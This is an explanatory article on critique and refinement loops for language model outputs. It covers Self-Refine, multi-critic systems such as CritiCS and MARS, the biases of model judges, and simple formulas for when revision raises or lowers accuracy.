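# Multi-critic critique and refinement loops for language model outputs

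## What a critique and refinement loop is

A colleague might object that the email "Send me the data ASAP" sounds rude. The writer then adds a greeting and asks instead, "Could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses this email to introduce a procedure in which a language model writes the draft, the objection and the rewrite.

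In a critique and refinement loop, a model drafts an output, a model criticises the draft, and a model rewrites it, often several times. The loop needs no retraining, only prompts and more computing time. In a multi-critic loop, several prompted copies of a model criticise the same draft, and another copy decides which suggestions the rewrite will follow. Researchers still disagree about whether such loops make outputs better or only produce different outputs from which a judge then picks.

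### The parts of a loop

A critic is a model, or a prompted copy of one, that reads a draft and states what is wrong with it or what to change. A reviser then rewrites the draft using the criticism. Suggestions from several critics can conflict (one asks for a shorter opening, another for more background in the same place), so some loops add a leader, a model that ranks the suggestions and decides which ones the reviser applies. Bae and Kim (2024) built their story-writing system CritiCS this way in *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation*. One pass of criticism, selection and revision is called a round.

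A single model can fill all of these roles under different prompts. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction*, Özdemir and Oztop (2026) run a programming loop as two conversations with one model. One prompt tells the model that it is a coder and must output only code. The other tells it that it is an expert who must find every problem in the coder's answer, from syntax errors to infinite loops. A role in a critic's prompt is called a persona. Other loops use personas such as editor or sociologist, in the hope that the same model will make different criticisms in different roles.

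Critics can also differ by chance. A language model writes by computing a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random, favoring higher scores. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the sampling temperature. When *T* is near zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, so five copies with the same prompt write nearly the same text. At 0.7, the setting in the *Self-Refine* experiments, they write five different texts. A revised draft will therefore usually differ from the first even if the criticism had no content.

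The last part is a stopping rule, and the simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Özdemir and Oztop instead let the critic, which cannot see the true answer, end the loop by writing "Decision: Correct". This saves computation on easy problems and avoids further changes to a program that is already correct, but it relies on the critic to recognise a correct program.

### Self-Refine, the single-model ancestor

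Self-refinement is the case in which one model drafts, criticises its own draft and revises it. Madaan and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model *M* receives a request *x* and writes a first draft *y*<sub>0</sub>.
2. **Criticise.** The same model receives the request and the current draft *y<sub>t</sub>*, and writes a criticism *f<sub>t</sub>*.
3. **Check whether to stop.** The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the criticism contains a signal that the draft needs no more work. The latest draft is then the output.
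4. **Revise.** The model receives the request with every earlier draft and criticism, writes *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, and returns to step 2.

The revision step is *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *M*(*p* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *f*<sub>0</sub> ‖ … ‖ *y<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *f<sub>t</sub>*), where *p* is the revision prompt and ‖ joins pieces of text. Keeping the history in the prompt is meant to stop the model from repeating mistakes. The criticism prompt includes worked examples that identify a particular phrase and propose a specific change. For instance, the criticism of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one is that it is slow and could use the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2 instead. The revised program uses the formula.

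Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with the OpenAI models of the time, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. The gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4 in a dialogue task, the refined replies received 74.6 percent of preferences and the drafts 25.4 percent. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 percent, but on school mathematics it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. This seems to be because a missing word is easier to notice than a wrong step in a fluent calculation. ChatGPT's criticism of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics rose above five points.

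Self-Refine also includes two checks on where the gain came from. In the first, the model kept rewriting without criticism. ChatGPT's score for making programs faster fell from 27.5 to 24.8, and its score for reversing the sentiment of a review fell from 43.2 to zero. In the second, ChatGPT wrote four independent drafts without criticism, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. This suggests that extra attempts alone would not have done as well, but it does not quite settle the matter, because a full run of Self-Refine can take nine generations (one draft, four criticisms and four rewrites) and the alternative had only four.

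### Peer debate and self-consistency

Peer debate also uses extra generations on one question, and studies of critique loops often use it for comparison. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. If they still disagree, a vote usually decides the answer. No copy is assigned the role of critic, and the other copies' answers take the place of a critique. In one of the paper's examples, two copies count the gems in a treasure chest and get 225 and 595. After reading the other's working, the copy with 225 changes its answer to 560 and then to 595, which is correct.

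Self-consistency selects an answer by vote, without any criticism. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample many independent answers (40 in their main experiments) and take the most common one. They reason that correct lines of thought tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. The method has no direct equivalent for open-ended writing, because forty short stories would all be different.

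### Model judges and their biases

Anyone can check a revised sum against the right answer, but with a revised story someone has to say which version they prefer, and collecting thousands of human comparisons is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses between two outputs. In direct scoring, it rates a single output on a numerical scale. With a rubric, it answers yes-or-no questions about the output, such as whether it contains commas.

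Model judges agree with people less than the usual figures suggest. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of spring 2026, on a standard collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The judges matched the human choice 79 to 85 percent of the time, excluding pairs that people called ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51.

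Some of the disagreement is systematic. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong order bias in all three judges it covered. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Many newer models have less order bias, but the amount varies widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of one position differs from 50 percent, and found a gap of 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

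The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so that a fair judge should call a tie. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the longer version by 44 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter by 12. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, since ordinary answers that differ in length also differ in many other ways. They are also closer to what a loop produces. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers grew wordier when a model kept rewriting them with no judge to stop it. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type), four of Soumik's five judges chose markdown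 73 to 97 percent of the time, on a sample where two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time.

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, put 620 questions from practising doctors to eight recent models, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did, with a mean gap of 1.22 places. Answer quality cannot explain the gap, because it compares rankings of the same answer.

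In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the earlier evidence for this bias to uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is also a poor judge of answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer almost by guessing. When they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often favoured that one nearly as much. They estimate that this uncertainty accounts for about nine-tenths of the measured preference. This explanation fits Ansari and colleagues' result less well, because guessing should lower a model's strong answers in the ranking as well as raise its weak ones, and all eight models ranked their own answers up. A writer and a judge that share the same mistaken beliefs could still produce that pattern without the judge recognising its own style.

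Whatever causes a model to favour its own text, using the same model to revise and to judge can move the draft towards what that model rates highly. The score will then rise whether or not a human reader sees an improvement. Pombal and colleagues found this preference most severe in pairwise comparison, a common way to judge a revision against its draft. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a related risk called "refinement-aware bias", in which a judge may score an answer differently because it came from self-refinement.

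### Three uses of criticism

The loops described so far use criticism to change the current output. They leave the model unchanged, so nothing carries over to the next request. Developers can also keep the revised outputs and train a model on them, as in constitutional self-critique, where a model criticises its drafts against written principles. The critique and revision then happen only during training, and individual revisions don't have to be very good as long as training on thousands of them improves the model. Criticism can also help a judge evaluate an answer. In critique assistance, a person or a weaker model reads the criticism and decides whether to accept the answer, without anyone revising it.

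Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, criticize labels such as "self-refine" and "self-reward" for conflating different aims. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because a criticism can be useful for one purpose but not another. An accurate objection may give a judge reason to reject an answer even if no reviser knows how to use it to improve the output. A vague complaint may prompt a livelier rewrite without helping a judge evaluate the answer.

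Helping a judge is the use closest to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human oversight go far enough in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may surpass us at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning under review. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a critic's arguments in training to help a weaker judge reward a stronger model. In oversight debate, two models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for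 Scalable Oversight* (2026) also counts training on written principles as scalable oversight, so the boundary between this use and the others is loose.

### Why criticism might help, and the rival explanation

One reason a model might improve its draft by criticizing it is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula, where finding values that make the formula true may take a long search, but checking proposed values only requires substituting them. Özdemir and Oztop note that programmers overlook errors in their own code but readily spot similar ones in other people's, and suppose that a model told to evaluate a program may likewise detect errors it would miss while writing one. A critic can also use the whole draft, whereas the drafting model had to write the opening before the rest existed.

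How far this carries over to prose is uncertain, because a criticism like "the ending feels flat" can't be tested exactly, as the formula can. Models that reason at length before answering also do some of their checking while producing the first draft, which leaves less for a critic to find.

A critique and refinement loop may improve outputs through extra attempts and selection rather than through criticism. Suppose a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87 percent, and a judge that can recognise the right answer would reach that success rate without any criticism. Selection also improves writing. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical draft.

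A loop that keeps the best version from several rounds is selecting among drafts. A loop whose critic asks for rewrites until it approves one is also selecting, though less obviously, since this amounts to drawing drafts until one passes. A loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the last draft doesn't select, so any gains must come from something else. Criticism may be the source, but Chen and colleagues mention two others that can inflate comparisons. The loop may fix the formatting of a draft that was right but in a form the scoring rejected, or it may benefit simply from more computing time.

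An equal-budget control helps separate the effect of good criticism from the effect of extra generations. It is a simpler method that gets as many generations or tokens as the loop. For example, a loop with one draft, three critics, a leader and a reviser uses six generations in its first round, so a fair comparison is six independent drafts with the same judge choosing among them. Comparing the loop with a single unrevised draft can't separate the two effects, because the loop uses five more generations.

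## How role-played critics and a leader revise a draft

CritiCS, a story-writing system by Bae and Kim, has every part of a multi-critic loop, and its prompts are public. An existing story generator called DOC writes a story plan, which lists the setting, the characters and a numbered series of events. CritiCS revises this plan in its first stage. DOC then expands the revised plan into several thousand words of prose, and CritiCS revises individual sentences of that prose in its second stage. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) plays the critics and the leader in both stages, and GPT-4 makes one decision at the end of the first stage.

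### Revising the plan

In the first call, the model receives the plan and creates three relevant experts to serve as critics, each with a profession and a focus. It also creates a leader, who will adopt one expert's opinion. For a plan set in a future society that outlaws emotions, the model created a sociologist, a psychologist specialising in emotions and a futurist. The leader is a literature editor or an expert in creative writing.

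Bae and Kim fit the personas to the story because critics without personas gave vaguer advice. For a plan about scientists who discover a powerful energy source, these critics suggested alternating between the characters' viewpoints, which would suit almost any story, or adding a parallel universe. Critics with personas asked how the ethical problems of the research might affect the rest of society.

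Each critic works on one criterion: an original theme and setting, an unusual structure, or an unusual ending. The critic's prompt explains the criterion; for structure, it lists flashbacks, shifts of viewpoint, references to other works, and characters who know that they are in a story. In a single call, the critic writes three suggestions, phrased as questions, and keeps the one that would most improve the plan's originality, coherence and interest. The leader then judges the three critics' chosen suggestions on the same qualities. Bae and Kim describe this step as a ranking, but they prompt the leader only to choose the best one. The reviser then rewrites the plan to follow that suggestion. It may add or reorder scenes but must keep the plan's format.

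```
REVISE PLAN (plan)
    write three critic personas and one leader persona to suit the plan
    saved = empty list
    repeat 3 times:
        for each criterion (theme and setting, structure, ending):
            the critic writes three suggestions and keeps one
        choice = the leader's pick from the three kept suggestions
        plan = the reviser's rewrite of the plan, following choice
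        add plan to saved
    return the evaluator's pick from saved
```

The evaluator is GPT-4, which reads the saved plans in random order and compares how interesting, coherent, creative and close to the premise they are. Bae and Kim added it because GPT-4 rated the plans as more creative but less coherent after further rounds, so the last plan was not reliably the best. The plan stage therefore involves selection as well as criticism, though selection probably adds less than it would among independent drafts, because successive versions of one plan are similar. The evaluator also cannot choose the original plan, because the published algorithm saves only the rewritten ones.

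Bae and Kim also use GPT-4 to score finished plans on nearly the same four questions as the evaluator, so a plan that has already won on those questions starts with an advantage. Their main comparisons use human readers, which avoids this problem.

A three-round run takes about 17 model calls after the first draft: one for the personas, five in each round (three critics, the leader and the reviser) and one for the evaluator. If the system writes new personas in every round, which the paper leaves open, the count is 19. Only three of these calls produce a plan. A control with the same number of calls could therefore give the evaluator as many as 17 plans to choose from instead of three.

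### From a critique to a new plan

In one of Bae and Kim's examples, the original plan has Aimee Kincaid come home from work to an empty apartment, where the silence makes her loneliness worse. A critic asked what would happen if the loneliness became a physical being that Aimee could interact with. The critic explained that this would add fantasy to the story and move it away from a traditional romance.

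The reviser added "Loneliness (personified)" to the character list and worked it into all four main events of the plan. Aimee meets Loneliness in the apartment, and a colleague, Kyle, visits and interrupts them. Aimee later tells Kyle about these encounters, and at the end she realises that Loneliness is weaker when she has company. In the finished story, Loneliness is a shadowy figure with long tendrils that whispers to Aimee that no one will ever understand her.

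The critique clearly caused this change, since no other part of the procedure would have added Loneliness to the cast list. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the reader wanted. Readers generally rated CritiCS plans as more creative than DOC's, but someone who asked for a realistic story about a lonely office worker now has a different story.

### Revising single sentences

The second stage is much smaller in scope. In the experiments, each round revises one randomly chosen sentence, so three rounds change three sentences in the whole story.

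```
REVISE TEXT (story)
    repeat 3 times:
        sentence = a random sentence from the story
        the Image critic suggests a new wording
        the Voice critic suggests a new wording
        put the leader's pick in place of the sentence
    return story
```

The Image critic looks for words that evoke sights, sounds, bodily sensations and thoughts. The Voice critic looks for a distinctive style, such as slang, rare words or unusual punctuation. Bae and Kim give these critics no personas because the criteria are already specific. They also leave out the evaluator because each round changes a different sentence, so the rounds don't produce competing versions. Each suggestion already contains the new wording, so three calls per round are enough.

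In one example, a character says, "I never thought anyone would understand." The Image critic suggested "I always believed my thoughts were whispers", followed by similar phrasing. The Voice critic suggested "Never did I reckon anyone would get it, y'know." The leader chose the Voice critic's line because it sounds more like speech. It is more distinctive, though a reader could reasonably prefer the original.

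### Choosing one suggestion or merging them

Choosing a single suggestion each round discards most of the advice. In three rounds of the plan stage, the critics write 27 suggestions and put nine of them forward, and the reviser applies three. Bae and Kim defend this by arguing that suggestions that are good separately can spoil a plan together. When they ran the system without a leader, the reviser received each round's three suggestions at once. In the resulting plan for a treasure-hunt story, kidnappers take the group's leader, Jake, and the others carry on without him. In the next event, "Jake and his friends" are investigating again, with no explanation. In the version with a leader, Jake is also captured, but his friends plan a rescue. This single pair of examples shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

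Other systems merge the suggestions. In *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering exam-style questions, critics called reviewers check an answer separately, and a leader called the meta-reviewer combines their comments into one piece of advice. The model that wrote the answer receives this advice but not the separate reviews. Wang and colleagues chose this design because having to sort through overlapping or conflicting comments might interfere with the model's correction of its answer.

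Merging in this sense still involves judgement. In one example, both reviewers rejected the answer to a physics question but for incompatible reasons, so passing on both comments would have produced contradictory advice. One reviewer derived the correct result, while the other made a mistake and got a different one. The meta-reviewer followed the reviewer whose derivation was complete, and the revised answer was right.

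To help the meta-reviewer decide whom to trust, MARS gives it a reliability score for each review. If a review has *N* tokens and the model gave token *t<sub>k</sub>* the probability *P*(*t<sub>k</sub>*), the score is

exp( (1/*N*) · Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *P*(*t<sub>k</sub>*) ),

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The meta-reviewer's prompt says to trust reviews above 0.8 and to be sceptical of those below 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because models tend to be overconfident when asked to state their own confidence. However, it measures how predictable the wording of a review is, which isn't the same as whether the objection is right. A stock complaint in familiar phrases could score higher than an unusual but correct one.

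A leader can also merge suggestions by fixed rules. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for revising film and theatre scripts in which four critics first read the whole script, for engagement, character, theme and narrative. The leader puts structural changes first, then changes that affect several scenes, then local details. It breaks ties by ranking narrative first, followed by character, theme and engagement. The leader keeps the higher-priority suggestion and merges in the lower one if the two are compatible, but otherwise drops it. Four more critics then go through the script scene by scene, and the system rejects any of their suggestions that conflict with the plan for the whole script. These rules make the leader's decisions more predictable, but they also build in a view about what matters in a script. When two otherwise tied suggestions conflict,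 the one about narrative overrides the one about engagement, even if the engagement suggestion is better.

A vote is another way to filter suggestions before merging them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, built RoundtableReview, which criticises research papers written by AI. It has six reviewers with roles such as academic expert, industry manager and technical expert. Each first writes up to three comments alone, and may not present a limitation that the paper already admits as a new weakness. The reviewers then assess one another's comments. If at least three of the other five reviewers disagree with a comment, the system drops it. The reviewer who wrote a surviving comment can keep, revise or withdraw it before the vote, in which the comment's score is

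*S* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α<sub>j</sub>β<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*,

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is +1 or −1 for each of the other five reviewers, *α<sub>j</sub>* is the authority of the role and *β<sub>j</sub>* is its relevance to the task. Comments with a score of zero or less go no further. A chair who has neither reviewed nor voted merges the rest.

The weights can let a minority of reviewers outvote the majority. Suppose the strategic leader, one of the six reviewers, proposes a comment, and only the academic expert and the cross-domain researcher support it. Their votes count for 1.8 (1.5 × 1.2) and 1.32 (1.1 × 1.2), a total of 3.12. The academic star, the industry manager and the technical expert vote against it with weights of 1.20, 0.90 and 0.99, a total of 3.09, so the comment is kept. Zhou and colleagues set these weights by tuning. All six reviewers are the same model with different prompts,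 so the academic expert's higher weight can't come from greater knowledge, except for what its literature search adds.

Unlike these comparisons, *Rubricon* (2026) isolates the effect of merging, although it merges scoring rubrics rather than critiques. For each task, a model drafted five rubrics. The best single draft had a correlation of 0.364 with rubrics written by people. Pooling all five drafts raised the correlation to 0.402 but also raised the average number of criteria from 21 to 103. A version that added missing criteria and pruned others reached 0.428 with 32 criteria. So the lower-scoring drafts contained useful material, and combining them selectively worked better than keeping everything. The benefit of pooling may be smaller for critiques, because a scorer can apply a hundred criteria one at a time, whereas a reviser has to satisfy all the advice in a single text.

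### A central leader or peers

With a central leader, one model's taste decides every revision. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, argue that this is a disadvantage in creative writing, because writers who receive the same advice will revise in the same direction. Their alternative has no leader and works as follows:

1. **Compose.** Three copies of a model, with personas such as humanistic, futuristic and ecological writer, each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words from the same prompt.
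2. **Review.** Each writer reads the other two drafts and comments on matters such as originality, consistency, imagery and character.
3. **Revise.** Each writer revises its own story using its first draft and the comments it received. It does not see how the others revised theirs.

The writers keep their personas for all three rounds, and the process costs about nine times as much as generating a single story. It differs from peer debate mainly in the restriction in the revision step. Agreement is useful when a question has one correct answer, but three writers who keep reading one another's work may end up writing the same story.

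Li and colleagues compared this peer version with one in which a teacher gives general advice, reads the students' drafts and sends back combined feedback. The peer version scored higher, both with GPT-4o as judge and on measures of how far the stories depart from classic science fiction. But the teacher's combined feedback is also less specific to each story than a peer's, so the versions differ in more than who gives the feedback. Scores fell with more than three writers, which Li and colleagues attribute to diluted feedback.

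Peer review also produces three stories and has no leader to choose among them. A user who wants only one has to add a selection step, so the final story benefits from both criticism and selection among three drafts. Similarity among the three stories also matters less to this user.

These designs differ in whether critics talk to each other. MARS keeps them apart, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of reviewers, whereas in a debate each added participant must read what all the others write. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a study of code review, objects that MARS removes all interaction between the agents and that its gain is small for a system with five agents (an author, three reviewers and a meta-reviewer). RoundtableReview's critics challenge one another, but only after writing their first comments independently, to keep them from agreeing too early.

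Under the MARS prompt, each reviewer must analyse the question, select an answer, and vote "right" if the author's answer matches. Each review therefore contains another attempt at the question, though not an independent one, because the reviewer has already seen the author's answer. The author, two reviewers, and a meta-reviewer, who also recommends an answer, together make up to four attempts before any revision. Some of the system's benefit may come from agreement among these attempts, as in self-consistency, rather than from the explanation of what went wrong.

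### One model or several

CritiCS, LLM Review and RoundtableReview each use one model for all their critics, so the critics differ only in their prompts, random variation in their outputs and, in RoundtableReview, the sources they search. Zhou and colleagues chose this so that no role would have the advantage of a stronger model. But the critics probably share the same gaps in knowledge. If the model gets a fact about physics wrong, prompting one copy to act as a sociologist and another as an editor won't correct the error.

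Wang and colleagues tested MARS on graduate-level science questions with mixtures of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x22B, the stronger model on these questions. With GPT-3.5 as the author, accuracy ranged from 35.3 to 39.0 percent and was highest when Mixtral supplied both the reviewers and the meta-reviewer. With Mixtral as the author, accuracy ranged from 41.7 to 46.4 percent, whichever models did the reviewing. The choice of author therefore mattered more than the choice of critics, and strong critics did not make the weaker author as accurate as the stronger one.

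The best result, 46.4 percent, came from a Mixtral author with GPT-3.5 in all the reviewing roles. The same system with Mixtral in every role scored 44.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a different style of reasoning helped, even from a weaker model. This may be true, but the difference of 2.4 points could easily be chance, because each figure comes from three runs of 100 questions, and the standard error of a score near 45 percent on 300 answers is about 2.9 points.

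### Whether the leader may reject every suggestion

The CritiCS leader must choose one of the three suggestions, even if all of them would make the plan worse. RoundtableReview can discard individual comments, but its chair's report always has three to six recommendations, however good the paper is. Rules like these always give the reviser something to change, whether or not the change improves the output.

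Revision is riskier when the task has a correct answer, because the draft may already be right. MARS has several safeguards against spoiling a correct answer. The reviewers are instructed not to look for faults that don't exist. The meta-reviewer can accept the answer unchanged, which ends the loop. After a rejection, the author is instructed to revise only if it strongly agrees with the advice, and otherwise to repeat the original answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken rejection can still lead the author to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

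Wang and colleagues also tried an "aggressive" reviewer persona that works against these safeguards by having to list at least two weaknesses even when the answer is correct. Accuracy fell in 11 of 15 comparisons when they gave the reviewers personas like this one and its "conservative" counterpart. After reading the reviews, they concluded that the aggressive reviewers' needless complaints confused the meta-reviewer and led to unnecessary corrections.

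No draft of a creative work is simply correct, so the decision to stop revising has to depend on a judgement of quality. Xie and colleagues have a model estimate how much each round has improved the script. When the improvement falls below a threshold, the system stops changing the plot and works only on dialogue and description. If the improvement stays below the threshold for a set number of further attempts, the loop ends. This prevents endless rewriting if the estimates are sound, but the loop would continue if the model rated changes as improvements just because they were new.

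### A person as leader

A person can take over any role in CritiCS. In one example, a user working on a story about a baby skeleton that rides a skateboard added a critique asking for skateboarding tricks, and the reviser added them to the plan. Other systems leave the decisions to a person from the start. The reviewer in *CoWriter* (2026) is a separate agent that reads the document and its stated goal but not the conversation in which the document took shape, so that its opinion doesn't depend on how the text was developed. It lists strengths, issues and suggested fixes, which the main agent brings to the human author. In *CritiqueCrew* (2026), a tool for interface designers, three critics label each objection with its severity and the component it concerns. A coordinator model takes the leader's place and groups the objections by component into an agenda for the designer, who decides what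 to do about them.

Bae and Kim tested the arrangement with three people, who each acted as leader for ten stories over three rounds. All 30 stories changed in response to the critiques, but only 25 of the revisions (83 percent) matched the content of the critique the leader had chosen. Raters' agreement on whether a revision matched was only fair (kappa 0.37), so this judgment was often subjective.

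The test measured whether the reviser followed instructions, not whether the stories improved. The result still matters for the fully automatic version, where the same kind of reviser receives the critique the leader chose and no one checks that the revision follows it. If about one revision in six departs from the chosen critique, some of the changes in a finished plan, for better or worse, come from the reviser rather than the critiques.

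## Formal arguments on when criticism raises quality

A critique and refinement loop can change every draft without improving drafts on average. Let *D* be the change in a draft's quality after one round. If criticism only adds variance, *D* is positive for some drafts and negative for others, but averages zero. Any gain then comes from a later step that keeps the good changes and discards the bad ones.

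For example, suppose *D* is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *d*. If a perfect judge keeps the better of the draft and the revision, quality rises by *d*/√(2π) on average, about 0.4*d*. Without the judge, the average rise is zero. A second independent draft would probably raise quality more than a revision, since a revision tends to resemble its draft. If the quality of independent drafts has a standard deviation of *s*, choosing the better of two raises quality by about 0.56*s* on average.

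Criticism contributes something of its own only if *D* averages above zero.

### Fixing wrong drafts and breaking right ones

The average is easiest to work out when a draft is either right or wrong. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, and the break rate *b* is the share of right drafts that it spoils. Accuracy after one round is

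*a*′ = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

It rises only if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*f*, outnumber the losses, *ab*.

Suppose a loop corrects 30 percent of wrong drafts and spoils 10 percent of right ones. If 70 of 100 drafts are right, it corrects 9 and spoils 7, so accuracy rises to 72 percent. If 95 are right, it corrects 1.5 and spoils 9.5, so accuracy falls to 87 percent. The loop's rates are the same in both cases, but accuracy falls in the second because there are fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to spoil.

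A critic's false alarms can produce these rates. Suppose the critic objects to 60 percent of wrong drafts and 20 percent of right ones, and half of the resulting rewrites flip the answer between right and wrong. If 95 of 100 drafts are right, the critic objects to 3 of the 5 wrong drafts and 19 of the 95 right ones. So 86 percent of its objections are mistaken, even though it is three times as likely to object to a wrong draft as to a right one.

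At 75 percent accuracy, the same loop corrects 7.5 drafts in 100 and spoils 7.5, so it adds variance without changing average accuracy. A judge who could always recognise the right version when either the draft or its revision was right would raise accuracy to 82.5 percent. Rewriting from scratch without criticism also leaves average accuracy unchanged, whatever its starting level, if the questions are equally hard. A fresh attempt is right with probability *a* whether or not the draft was right, so *f* = *a*, *b* = 1 − *a*, and the formula gives *a* again.

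Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches the limit *L* = *f*/(*f* + *b*):

*a<sub>t</sub>* = *L* + (1 − *f* − *b*)<sup>*t*</sup>(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *L*).

With the rates above, the limit is 75 percent from any starting point.

| Rounds | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 74.4% | 77.6% |
| Limit | 75.0% | 75.0% |

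Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula. Their "critique score" is the fix rate, and their "confidence level" is one minus the break rate. They measured both in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fit closely in tests that drew on eight models and eight benchmarks. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B at six levels from 0 to 100 percent, and accuracy converged to the same value each time, so with enough rounds a loop erases the advantage of a better first draft. When they prompted the model with "Are you sure?" on school mathematics, that value was below the starting accuracy, and the answers got worse.

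The formula assumes that the fix and break rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but their procedure makes this result more likely. In each round, they gave the model only its latest answer and asked it the question again. Self-Refine keeps all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, so its rates may change as the history grows.

Rates can also change because a loop corrects the easy mistakes first. Suppose that in each round, revision has a 60 percent chance of correcting any given draft in one half of the wrong drafts and no chance of correcting those in the other half. The fix rate is 30 percent in the first round, but it falls to 17 percent of the remaining mistakes in the second. The break rate may fall too, because the right answers that survive tend to be the ones that revision is less likely to break. The true limit could therefore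 be higher or lower than the first round suggests.

If revision never makes a right answer wrong, the limit on accuracy is 100 percent. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by ending revision as soon as an answer was right, and accuracy rose well above the usual limit. But this requires knowing which answers are right, and the gain then comes from selection. They therefore treat picking the best of many samples as a special case of their theory.

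### Critics that share their mistakes

A loop might avoid some false alarms by using several critics, since others may not share one critic's mistaken objection. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each critic scores a draft with an error of variance *s*², and the errors of any two critics have correlation *r*. Each error then consists of a shared component, with variance *rs*², and an individual component, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging *n* scores divides the individual variance by *n* but leaves the shared variance as it was. The average therefore has an error variance of

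*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging three critics with independent errors leaves 33 percent of a single critic's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, three critics leave 73 percent and ten leave 64 percent, and adding more can never bring it below 60 percent. Ten such critics are worth about 1.6 independent ones. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), Kohli (2026) found that panels of model judges have far fewer effective votes than members because their errors are correlated.

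Reducing the correlation therefore helps more than adding critics. Three critics with a correlation of 0.2 leave 47 percent of the variance, which is less than any number of critics with a correlation of 0.6 can leave. Personas may lower the correlation by directing critics' attention to different parts of a draft, but not when the errors come from gaps in knowledge that the critics share.

The formula applies to scores, such as ratings of a draft's quality, but not to cases where three critics notice three different flaws. Their suggestions then add to one another, and the loop needs a way to choose among them.

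### A leader that ranks imperfectly

Suppose three suggestions would change the quality of a draft by independent amounts, drawn from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The best of the three is on average 0.85*σ* better than a typical suggestion. A leader that judges each effect with an error of standard deviation *τ* won't always find the best one, and the expected effect of its choice is

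*μ* + 0.85*σ* · *σ*/√(*σ*² + *τ*²).

The fraction is the correlation between the leader's scores and the true effects. The gain over a typical suggestion shrinks to 0.60*σ* if the leader's errors are as large as the differences between suggestions (*τ* = *σ*), and to 0.38*σ* if the errors are twice as large (*τ* = 2*σ*).

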